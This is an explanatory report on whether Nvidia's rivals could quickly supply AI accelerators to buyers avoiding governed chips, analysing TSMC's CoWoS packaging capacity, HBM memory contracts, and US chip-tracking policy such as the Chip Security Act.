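# Could AMD, Google, Amazon and other chip designers replace Nvidia quickly? Packaging and memory supply as a limit

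## What would buyers need if they left Nvidia?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the accelerators that most of the industry uses and sells them as GPUs (graphics processing units). AMD sells a competing line. Google designed the TPU and Amazon designed Trainium for their own data centres. Other large technology companies have since designed their own accelerators, usually with help from a partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek. The industry calls an accelerator designed by or for one large buyer a custom accelerator, or ASIC.

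None of these designers has a factory that could make its accelerators. Nearly all of them send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and they buy memory from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, and American legislators want to know where exported chips end up. One response is the governed chip, which has features or conditions of sale that let someone verify or limit its use. If Nvidia's chips came on such terms and its rivals' did not, buyers who disliked the terms might turn to AMD, Google or a custom design. Whether they could get those chips would depend on the supply of what is needed to make them, including packaging and memory.

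### From wafer to rack

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, starts at TSMC as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC's machines print and etch billions of transistors onto the wafer, layer by layer, and a saw then cuts it into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A B200 has two logic dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

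Logic dies can process numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap. The memory maker thins memory chips, stacks eight, twelve or more on a base die, and runs vertical copper connections through the stack. Each stack exchanges data with the logic die over at least a thousand lines at once. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so the stacks have to sit within millimetres of the logic die, on a layer with far finer wires. A B200 has eight stacks.

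TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM stacks using a process called CoWoS, or chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It places them side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring, while the interposer is still part of a wafer. It then cuts up the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate, a larger base that connects to the circuit board. A test house runs the finished units at speed and discards any that fail. Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the rest on boards and build the boards into racks with networking, power and cooling. Nvidia's best-known Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs.

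The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be on hand when packaging begins. For an accelerator that ships on 1 June 2027, TSMC would make the logic dies around 9 February and package them around 6 April. Epoch AI treats these lags as ranges because no company publishes them. They don't include the time a server maker needs to build and install a rack after the chip ships.

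These times cover only the work itself and exclude any time in a queue. They assume the designer already has an allocation, meaning a share of output that the supplier has promised for a given period. If TSMC and a memory maker both agreed today to give AMD larger allocations, AMD would still wait about four months for extra accelerators made from new wafers, and that wait would begin only once both had agreed.

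### Why one missing part stops the chip

An accelerator takes its inputs in fixed proportions. Ignoring defects, the number of B200s that Nvidia can finish is

N = min(L / 2, H / 8, P)

where L is the number of logic dies, H the number of HBM stacks and P the number of units that TSMC has room to package. Suppose Nvidia had 200,000 logic dies, 640,000 stacks and packaging for 90,000 units. The dies would be enough for 100,000 accelerators, but the memory would be enough for only 80,000, and 80,000 is what Nvidia could ship. More wafers would not help. Another 80,000 stacks would raise the total to 90,000, at which point packaging becomes the limit and further memory is useless.

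A designer can plan a smaller chip with fewer memory stacks, but would then have to design and test a new package for it. Defects also increase the number of parts needed, because one bad connection made during packaging can ruin the good parts around it. In a B200, that could mean losing two logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, computers and other products. Accelerator designers who want more logic can therefore try to outbid phone makers, but those who want more packaging or HBM are mostly bidding against each other. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. Its evidence is stronger for packaging,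 where it compares use with estimated capacity. For HBM, it compares purchases with the size of the market in dollars, which doesn't show whether memory makers could have produced more.

### The three versions of CoWoS

TSMC offers three main variants of CoWoS, which differ in the interposer. The interposer in CoWoS-S is a single piece of silicon, which allows very fine wiring. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for the H100, the GPU that came before Blackwell. But large silicon interposers are expensive and fragile, and they become hard to make well once they exceed about three times the area of a lithography exposure.

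CoWoS-R replaces the silicon in the interposer with layers of polymer and copper. It costs less and tolerates mechanical stress better, but its wiring is coarser. CoWoS-L also uses mostly polymer and copper, with small silicon bridges embedded where neighbouring dies need the densest connections. This allows larger packages, and Nvidia chose it for Blackwell, whose two logic dies have to work as one.

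A designer cannot send a chip laid out for one CoWoS variant down the production line for another. It would have to redesign the package and qualify it, which means testing samples until designer and manufacturer both trust the result. Total CoWoS capacity therefore overstates what any single rival could use at short notice.

### Who sells and who keeps

Buyers who left Nvidia for AMD, Google or Amazon would still depend on TSMC, which makes chips for all four companies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic production. It makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4N and 4NP processes, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 on a 5-nanometre process, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 on a 3-nanometre process.

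Nvidia and AMD sell chips to outside customers and hold stock in anticipation of orders. Google and Amazon make accelerators primarily for their own data centres, so most outsiders who use a TPU or a Trainium rent time on it. A company that wants to own its hardware therefore has fewer alternatives to Nvidia than one willing to rent, and AMD is the leading one. AMD might fill a small order quickly from stock, but much of a chip company's inventory is raw material or half-finished work that has to pass through the same packaging lines before use.

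### What a governed Nvidia chip is today

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. A neocloud's main business is renting out AI computing, unlike a general cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there.

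Senators also worry about the remote use of chips in other countries. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

These terms are mild, since Nvidia describes a way to verify where a chip is and says nothing about slowing it down or switching it off. It is also unclear how well the tool would work against a determined smuggler. When Reuters asked whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not elaborate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Stricter terms may follow, as Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman,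 plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be checked before the chip could connect.

Some of the conditions on a neocloud come from government and would remain if it changed supplier. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to restricted technology through data centres in third countries. Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide, but a neocloud should not expect to avoid it by buying AMD hardware instead. The Fleet Intelligence requirement, by contrast, is Nvidia's own condition of sale.

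### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend location checks to the whole industry. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central provision, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for "any covered integrated circuit product" that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The requirement would apply to covered products regardless of which company designed them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said the aim was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

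The mechanism need not be part of the chip. Commerce could choose among inspections of the buyer's site, company attestations, and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. If Commerce chose only inspections, a governed chip could be physically identical to an ungoverned one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that unless the visits are random or at very short notice, an owner could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive.

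The industry has disputed whether the stronger options would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who cosponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

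The act has come close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it with two other export-control measures in a package of amendments to that bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Scott gave his approval on 3 December. Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says this was the last approval outstanding and that Congress could release the defence bill within days. As of 4 December, the act was not yet law.

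Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before Scott's committee on the day of that approval. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company could stop it alone and that industry and government would have to work together. He did not mention the Chip Security Act there, but did say that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

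If the act became law in December 2026 with the March text unchanged, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Until Commerce did so, Nvidia's own terms would require its foreign neocloud customers to verify their chips' locations, but the act would not require AMD to ask the same of its customers. Even afterwards, the provision would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

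### Wanting to switch and being able to

A neocloud in Malaysia might dislike Fleet Intelligence because it worries about what the software reveals to Nvidia or to American auditors, or because it expects the location check to later become a licence to operate. It might also have something to hide. Surveys or sales figures might one day show how many buyers feel this way, and how strongly. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that the wish to leave Nvidia is real and widespread.

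A buyer that left Nvidia would still need an accelerator that runs its customers' software, from a designer willing to sell it. That designer would need logic dies, HBM and packaging beyond what it has already committed to other customers. AMD's MI350 accelerators, like Nvidia's B200, each use eight HBM stacks. If foreign neoclouds wanted 100,000 MI350s in place of Nvidia's chips, AMD would need 800,000 more stacks and enough TSMC packaging capacity for all of the accelerators. The switch would free a similar amount of Nvidia's HBM and packaging supply, but Nvidia could use it for other customers, and neither TSMC nor the memory makers would have to give it to AMD.

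## Who holds TSMC's packaging capacity, and how fast is it growing?

In 2025 Nvidia used more of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity than all other customers combined. *Methodology*, which documents Epoch AI's dataset on chip components, gives Nvidia's share as 58.5%, or about 377,000 wafers. The industry counts packaging in interposer wafers, each of which holds several packages.

| Designer | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM, by value |
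|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 58.5% | 69% |
| Google | 81,000 | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 8.6% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 45,000 | about 7% | 6% |
| Other users, idle capacity and error | about 85,000 | about 13% | about 10% |

Amazon's CoWoS figures and the whole last row come from subtracting the other estimates from Epoch AI's totals. The four designers together used about 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM, but 10% of advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. The four designers' shares are slightly lower here than in Epoch AI's shorter study, which assumed a smaller supply of packaging and different production lags, but the difference is too small to change anything that follows.

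Nvidia also took most of the growth. Epoch AI's figures imply that the supply of CoWoS wafers rose by about 290,000 between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's use rose by 190,000, Google's by 30,000 and AMD's by 6,000. AMD may not have wanted much more, because demand for its MI325X accelerator was disappointing that year and export controls disrupted sales of its MI308X, so the figures don't show that TSMC turned it away.

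### How Epoch AI counts wafers

No designer publishes the number of CoWoS wafers it uses, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. It divides each company's accelerator revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold in each quarter. To allow for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's chips to the quarter before.

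Sales figures leave out accelerators that a company built but did not sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a model it designed for China, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Nvidia also had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. These chips had passed through TSMC's packaging lines, and Epoch AI adds them to Nvidia's total.

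The next step converts accelerators into wafers:

CoWoS wafers = accelerators / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. If 15 packages fit on a wafer and 95% of them work, a million accelerators need about 70,000 wafers. The calculation for logic wafers is similar but also allows for faulty dies, which typically make up 15% to 50% of the dies on an advanced wafer. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because Micron and others state the size of the market that way.

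Calculating a company's share also requires TSMC's total CoWoS capacity, which TSMC does not disclose. Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from two trade sources, SemiWiki and TrendForce, and assumes that capacity grew linearly between year-ends.

Nearly every number in this chain is uncertain. Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time with values picked at random from those ranges. It reports the median result and the interval containing the middle 90%. Some of these intervals are wide. To estimate Google's output in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI started with the $10.7 billion in AI revenue forecast by Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU. It removed 40% for networking chips and assigned 85% of the rest to Google. That gave 441,000 TPUs, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

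### Checks and gaps

Other analysts get similar answers. JP Morgan estimated that AMD used 52,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. It estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, though Broadcom's total may include chips for other customers such as Meta. SemiWiki puts AMD at 8% of demand and Google at 13%, but this is weaker evidence than JP Morgan's estimates because Epoch AI also relied on SemiWiki to estimate total capacity. If industry estimates of TSMC's capacity were all too low, Epoch AI's shares would be too high, and its 10,000 simulations would not reveal the error.

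Google and Amazon probably used somewhat more packaging capacity than the table shows. Their manufacturing partners hold their unfinished chips, so Epoch AI has no balance sheet to estimate that stock from. Epoch AI also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers.

The last row of the table combines capacity used by designers that Epoch AI does not track with idle lines, partners' stock and error. In *AI Chip Components*, the page that presents the data, Epoch AI warns against reading the row as spare capacity that a rival could have used.

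Some of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity may have gone unused in 2025. The four designers used 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, but after TSMC opened new lines, their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S stock was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, the variant that Blackwell needs, remained scarce. In Epoch AI's model, AMD, Google and Amazon all used CoWoS-S, so a rival that wanted more packaging that summer might have found some. The quarterly estimates are less reliable than the annual ones, though, and any slack had gone by July 2026, when TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

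### From 14,000 wafers a month to 200,000

TSMC reached this point despite one of the industry's fastest expansions. Its monthly CoWoS capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | analysts' estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | analysts' estimate |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | analysts' estimate |
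| 2026 | over 130,000 | expected |
| 2027 | about 200,000, with hopes of 240,000–260,000 | reported target |
| 2028 | 260,000 | reported target |

Epoch AI collected the estimates up to 2025. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from equipment suppliers, as reported by the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES and summarized in Chinese in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). DIGITIMES's English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributes the 2027 figure to "market chatter". Suppliers see TSMC's equipment plans, so their claims carry some weight, but TSMC has not confirmed any of them.

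The 2028 target of 260,000 wafers a month is less well supported. It comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a machine-assisted summary of an article in Taiwan's *TechNews*. It is also hard to reconcile with the more optimistic forecasts for 2027. If TSMC reached 260,000 by the end of 2027, the target would mean no growth in 2028. More likely, TSMC will end 2027 nearer 200,000 and reach 260,000 later.

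TSMC originally planned to reach 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, but suppliers now expect more than 130,000, roughly 18% above the plan. Demand has been intense throughout, so this is useful evidence of how much TSMC can add when customers press it. The same percentage increase in 2027 would raise 200,000 wafers a month to about 236,000.

### What customers want in 2026 and 2027

Morgan Stanley, another bank, has forecast how many CoWoS wafers each customer will want. Its mid-2026 figures are public only through second-hand reports, so some caution is warranted.

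| Customer | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,200,000 | 45% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 530,000 | 20% |
| All others | 470,000 | 34% | 950,000 | 35% |
| Total | 1,380,000 | | 2,680,000 | |

Nvidia's share falls by about 11 percentage points, but its demand rises by 420,000 wafers. AMD's demand quadruples, and it gains almost all the share Nvidia loses. On these numbers, rivals are already due to grow very quickly even if no buyers leave Nvidia over governance features. If buyers did leave, their orders would add to that growth and compete with it for the same packaging lines.

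Not all of AMD's 530,000 wafers would become accelerators, because Morgan Stanley's forecast covers everything that goes through CoWoS, including server processors and network chips. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that the bank attributes the shift to agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), which needs more ordinary processors. AMD is a large maker of those. Wei described the same renewed demand for processors to analysts in July. A neocloud can't replace its Nvidia GPUs with server processors, and the published figures do not show how many of AMD's wafers are for accelerators. A growth rate calculated from Epoch AI's 2025 figures and Morgan Stanley's forecast would also be unreliable, because Epoch AI counts only accelerators.

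These figures are also forecasts of demand, which TSMC may be unable to meet. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, TSMC can package about 1.2 million wafers during the year. Customers would want 15% more. In 2027, a steady rise to 200,000 a month would give TSMC just under 2 million wafers, while demand would be 2.68 million, about 35% higher. Even if capacity reached 260,000 a month by December 2027, TSMC could package only 2.34 million that year. Outside packagers, which are also expanding, might fill part of the gap, and Morgan Stanley may already be counting them. Some customers may also be asking for more than they will use.

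Wei told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC discounts the total when it decides how much capacity to build. It also checks the buildings and racks at customers' data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage. A rival to Nvidia asking TSMC for a larger allocation would presumably do better if its buyers had finished buildings with power.

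TSMC moves capacity between customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC had adjusted its allocations because major customers had changed their orders, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity. That capacity was for wafers rather than packaging, and Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging.

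### What sets the pace

To add packaging capacity, TSMC needs buildings, machines to put in them, and processes that produce few faulty packages. The buildings take the longest, and new packaging plants need about three years to reach full output, according to *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a short item on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. If that is right, the plants behind the 2027 target were already under way by 2024 or 2025, and a plant that TSMC approved today would reach full output around the end of 2029.

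In July Wei said that TSMC would build 13 factories for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. Suppliers say crews at the new sites are working almost around the clock. Wei also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would pay for four or more factories, some for packaging. He gave no schedule for Arizona and said that it would depend on the market. In October he counted nearly 25 construction projects worldwide, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call.

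TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Between 10% and 20% of that, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, goes to packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. TSMC kept the budget unchanged in October, although it raised its forecast of revenue growth from slightly over 40% to about 44%. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects capital spending of $85 billion in 2027. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, but its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that spending over the next three years would be much higher than over the past three.

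Even where TSMC already has a building, it must wait for machines. Suppliers cited by DIGITIMES said in July that they needed at least seven to nine months to build and deliver an order. In October, 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026), an AI-written digest of a Chinese news agency's story, put lead times at six to eight months, up from three to six. The two ranges may cover different machines. A packaging machine that TSMC ordered on 7 December 2026 would probably arrive between June and September 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. If the machine started work in September, the first accelerators from it would ship in November. New machines would therefore help in perhaps the last one or two of the twelve months after buyers decided to leave Nvidia.

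In July, toolmakers were also complaining that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its 2027 orders among them. They feared a price war followed by late deliveries. Six days after the complaints were reported, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottlenecks to its expansion. Both sides have an interest in their own account, since toolmakers want firm, early orders at good prices and a finance chief wants investors to trust the plan. Huang's claim has some support, because TSMC looks set to finish 2026 ahead of its original target.

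Almost all growth in TSMC's packaging output now has to come from more production lines, because better yields would add very little. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, May 2026) reports CoWoS yields above 98%, so even a perfect process would raise output by about 2%. Yields were a problem in 2024, when TSMC was learning to make CoWoS-L packages for Blackwell and had to change a mask, the stencil that defines the wiring.

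Packaging lines are getting slower because designers want larger packages with more HBM. HardverFokusz.hu reports that each machine processes fewer of these packages per hour and that testing takes longer. Larger packages also use up wafers faster. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area of a single lithography exposure and is developing sizes of nine and fourteen times. Judging by area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size, 9 of the next and 5 of the largest. The real numbers are lower because rectangular packages waste space at the edge of a round wafer.

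The rise from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 may not produce 54% more accelerators. If designers move to larger packages at the same time, the number of accelerators could rise much less, or even fall, though each would contain more silicon and do more work. TSMC hopes to recover some of the lost space with CoPoS, a process in development that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

### The price rise under discussion

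In late October 2026, several outlets reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%. 许, in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, traces the story to supply-chain sources in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, which attributed the possible increase to demand spreading from GPUs to server processors and custom accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* noted that TSMC had not confirmed it. Two years earlier, TweakTown's *TSMC has price increases of 5-10% for 3nm, 5nm processes* similarly reported that CoWoS prices would rise by 15% to 20% in January 2025.

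An increase of this size would deter almost no one. Epoch AI assumes a price of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer. A 20% rise would add $3,400 to the price of a CoWoS-L wafer, or about $230 to the cost of making each accelerator if 15 packages fit on the wafer. The four designers spent $52.1 billion on accelerator components in 2025, including $8.3 billion on packaging and $31.5 billion on memory. A 20% rise in packaging prices would therefore add about 3% to the cost of components, which are only part of what a buyer pays for.

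A higher price also wouldn't bring more packaging soon, because TSMC says it is already expanding as fast as it can, and it would still wait months for machines. The effect could be larger over several years, but wafer sales give TSMC a stronger reason to expand than the price of packaging does. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of its revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and most of the rest came from wafers. TSMC may lose the sale of the logic dies inside every accelerator it cannot package. Wei said in July that this is why he would welcome competing packaging from Intel.

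To end the shortage by price alone, TSMC would have to raise its prices by far more than 20%. Wei has ruled that out, saying that TSMC does not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers could not survive it and he doesn't want to squeeze them out of the market. Because TSMC keeps its prices below what the most eager customers would pay, it has to decide who gets the capacity, and AMD could offer more than Nvidia for a packaging line and still not get it.

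## Who gets the high-bandwidth memory, and when will more arrive?

If TSMC gave AMD another packaging line, AMD would still need HBM to put in the packages. Its three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, build it from DRAM, which is also the working memory of ordinary computers and phones. They therefore decide how much of their output becomes HBM and how much goes into everything else. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares of revenue:

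| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q1 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% | 24% |

The Chinese company CXMT had another 10% of DRAM revenue, but Counterpoint lists no HBM sales for it.

Samsung may have since taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein made the estimate indirectly, from South Korean export statistics, by matching provinces to each company's factories. Consistent with this, Samsung told investors in October that its share of the HBM market had caught up with its share of the DRAM market.

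### How much of 2027 is left

In August DIGITIMES reported that the three companies had committed all the DRAM and HBM they would make in 2027. The report relied on unnamed industry sources and did not identify the buyers, according to it-daily's *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity* (2026). The companies' latest results largely confirm the report's claim about HBM.

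| Maker | HBM for 2027 | Long-term contracts, all memory | Output committed, all memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (28 October) | prices and volumes settled | 14 customers | over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
| Samsung (29 October) | sold out | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | aims for 60–70% of 2030 capacity |
| Micron (30 September) | mostly under contract | 26 contracts | over 75% of 2027 output |

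The first two rows come from Korean reports on the companies' earnings calls, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) and *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). The third comes from a Chinese report, *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

Micron was the only supplier with 2027 HBM left to sell, and it had little. If it keeps its 18% share and had contracts for at least half of its 2027 HBM, at most 9% of the world's supply for that year was open to new buyers at the end of September. Micron may have sold some of that in the two months since.

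SK Hynix went further and told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that claim counts purchases still under negotiation as well as signed contracts (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*). Signed contracts cover just over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, and SK Hynix plans to keep the share near that level so it can use the rest to respond to the market. A rival can therefore still bargain for 2028 HBM, but for 2027 it would need a memory maker to give another customer less than that customer expected.

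Customers have asked SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and Samsung also has requests for extra HBM that it cannot meet. Some of this demand may be inflated, because a buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to double it. Contracts that require a deposit make it more expensive to inflate an order.

### The new contracts

Memory makers and their customers used to agree on each year's supply in July and August of the previous year. They now sign contracts for up to five years, and some of SK Hynix's customers have asked for longer ones. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that prices in SK Hynix's contracts can move within an agreed band and that customers put down deposits.

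Micron's contracts are "take-or-pay", so a customer must pay for the agreed amount of memory even if it does not want it. The contracts represent about $150 billion of future sales, and the longest run to 2031. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, most of it cash that Micron already holds. Google or Amazon could find a deposit of several billion dollars far more easily than a start-up designing its first accelerator could.

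According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), major customers have reportedly even offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. But such offers would secure future supply and do little for anyone who needs memory in 2027.

None of the three makers has published how much HBM each customer will get. The number of contracts is a poor guide because the contracts cover all kinds of memory, and Samsung's customers include makers of phones, cars and network equipment. Past use is the best evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) still ranks Nvidia first in demand this year, with Google's demand growing fastest. Nvidia therefore probably holds the most 2027 supply. Whether a memory maker could redirect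 that supply to a rival depends on contract terms that are not public.

### Why high prices bring so little extra memory

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 385% higher than a year earlier. If the makers shipped 25% more memory than a year earlier, which is about the rate at which SK Hynix expects demand to grow in 2027, the average price would have nearly quadrupled. Supply elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in price, would be about 0.09. That overstates how much supply responded to price, because the makers had planned part of the increase before prices rose.

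A memory maker could still produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, since both start on similar wafers in the same factories. But Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which makers began shipping in volume this year, and to rise again with HBM4E in 2027.

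HBM chips need room for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If a factory adds each of twelve chips successfully 99% of the time, about 11% of its stacks will fail. Samsung expects the problem to grow, because chips for HBM4E and the generation after it are larger and need more steps to lay down their metal wiring.

Falling sales of phones and PCs could free some wafers for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three or four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and they think the memory makers have already planned for that.

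### When ordinary memory pays as well

Until 2026, HBM was much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, so memory makers had a good reason to convert production lines to it. That reason weakened as shortages drove up the price of ordinary DRAM. In the quarter that ended in May 2025, the Micron unit that sells HBM had a gross margin of 58%, compared with 24% for its mobile and PC unit. A year later the margins were 83% and 87%, according to the results Micron (2026) published in June. The comparison is imperfect because the first unit also sells ordinary memory to cloud companies.

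Margins also understate how much a maker gives up by choosing HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. If that comparison is per bit, as is usual in the industry, a wafer used for HBM would earn about a third as much as one used for conventional DRAM.

HBM prices were low partly because buyers had agreed to them before the shortage became so severe. TrendForce expects prices to rise sharply in 2027. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, reports that SK Hynix has already built the increase into next year's deals and expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow. Micron expects the same. Memory makers would then give up less profit by making HBM, but neither company has said that HBM will become more profitable than ordinary DRAM again. A chip designer that wants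 more than its agreed share will probably have to pay above the new contract price to get memory makers to shift wafers from ordinary memory to HBM.

### New factories

Beyond converting lines, the makers need more clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which they process wafers.

| Factory | Owner | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK Hynix | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
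| Yongin, South Korea, first factory | SK Hynix | output starts to build up in 2027 |
| M17, Cheongju | SK Hynix | clean rooms to open in stages |
| Idaho 1, United States | Micron | first wafers in the second half of 2027 |
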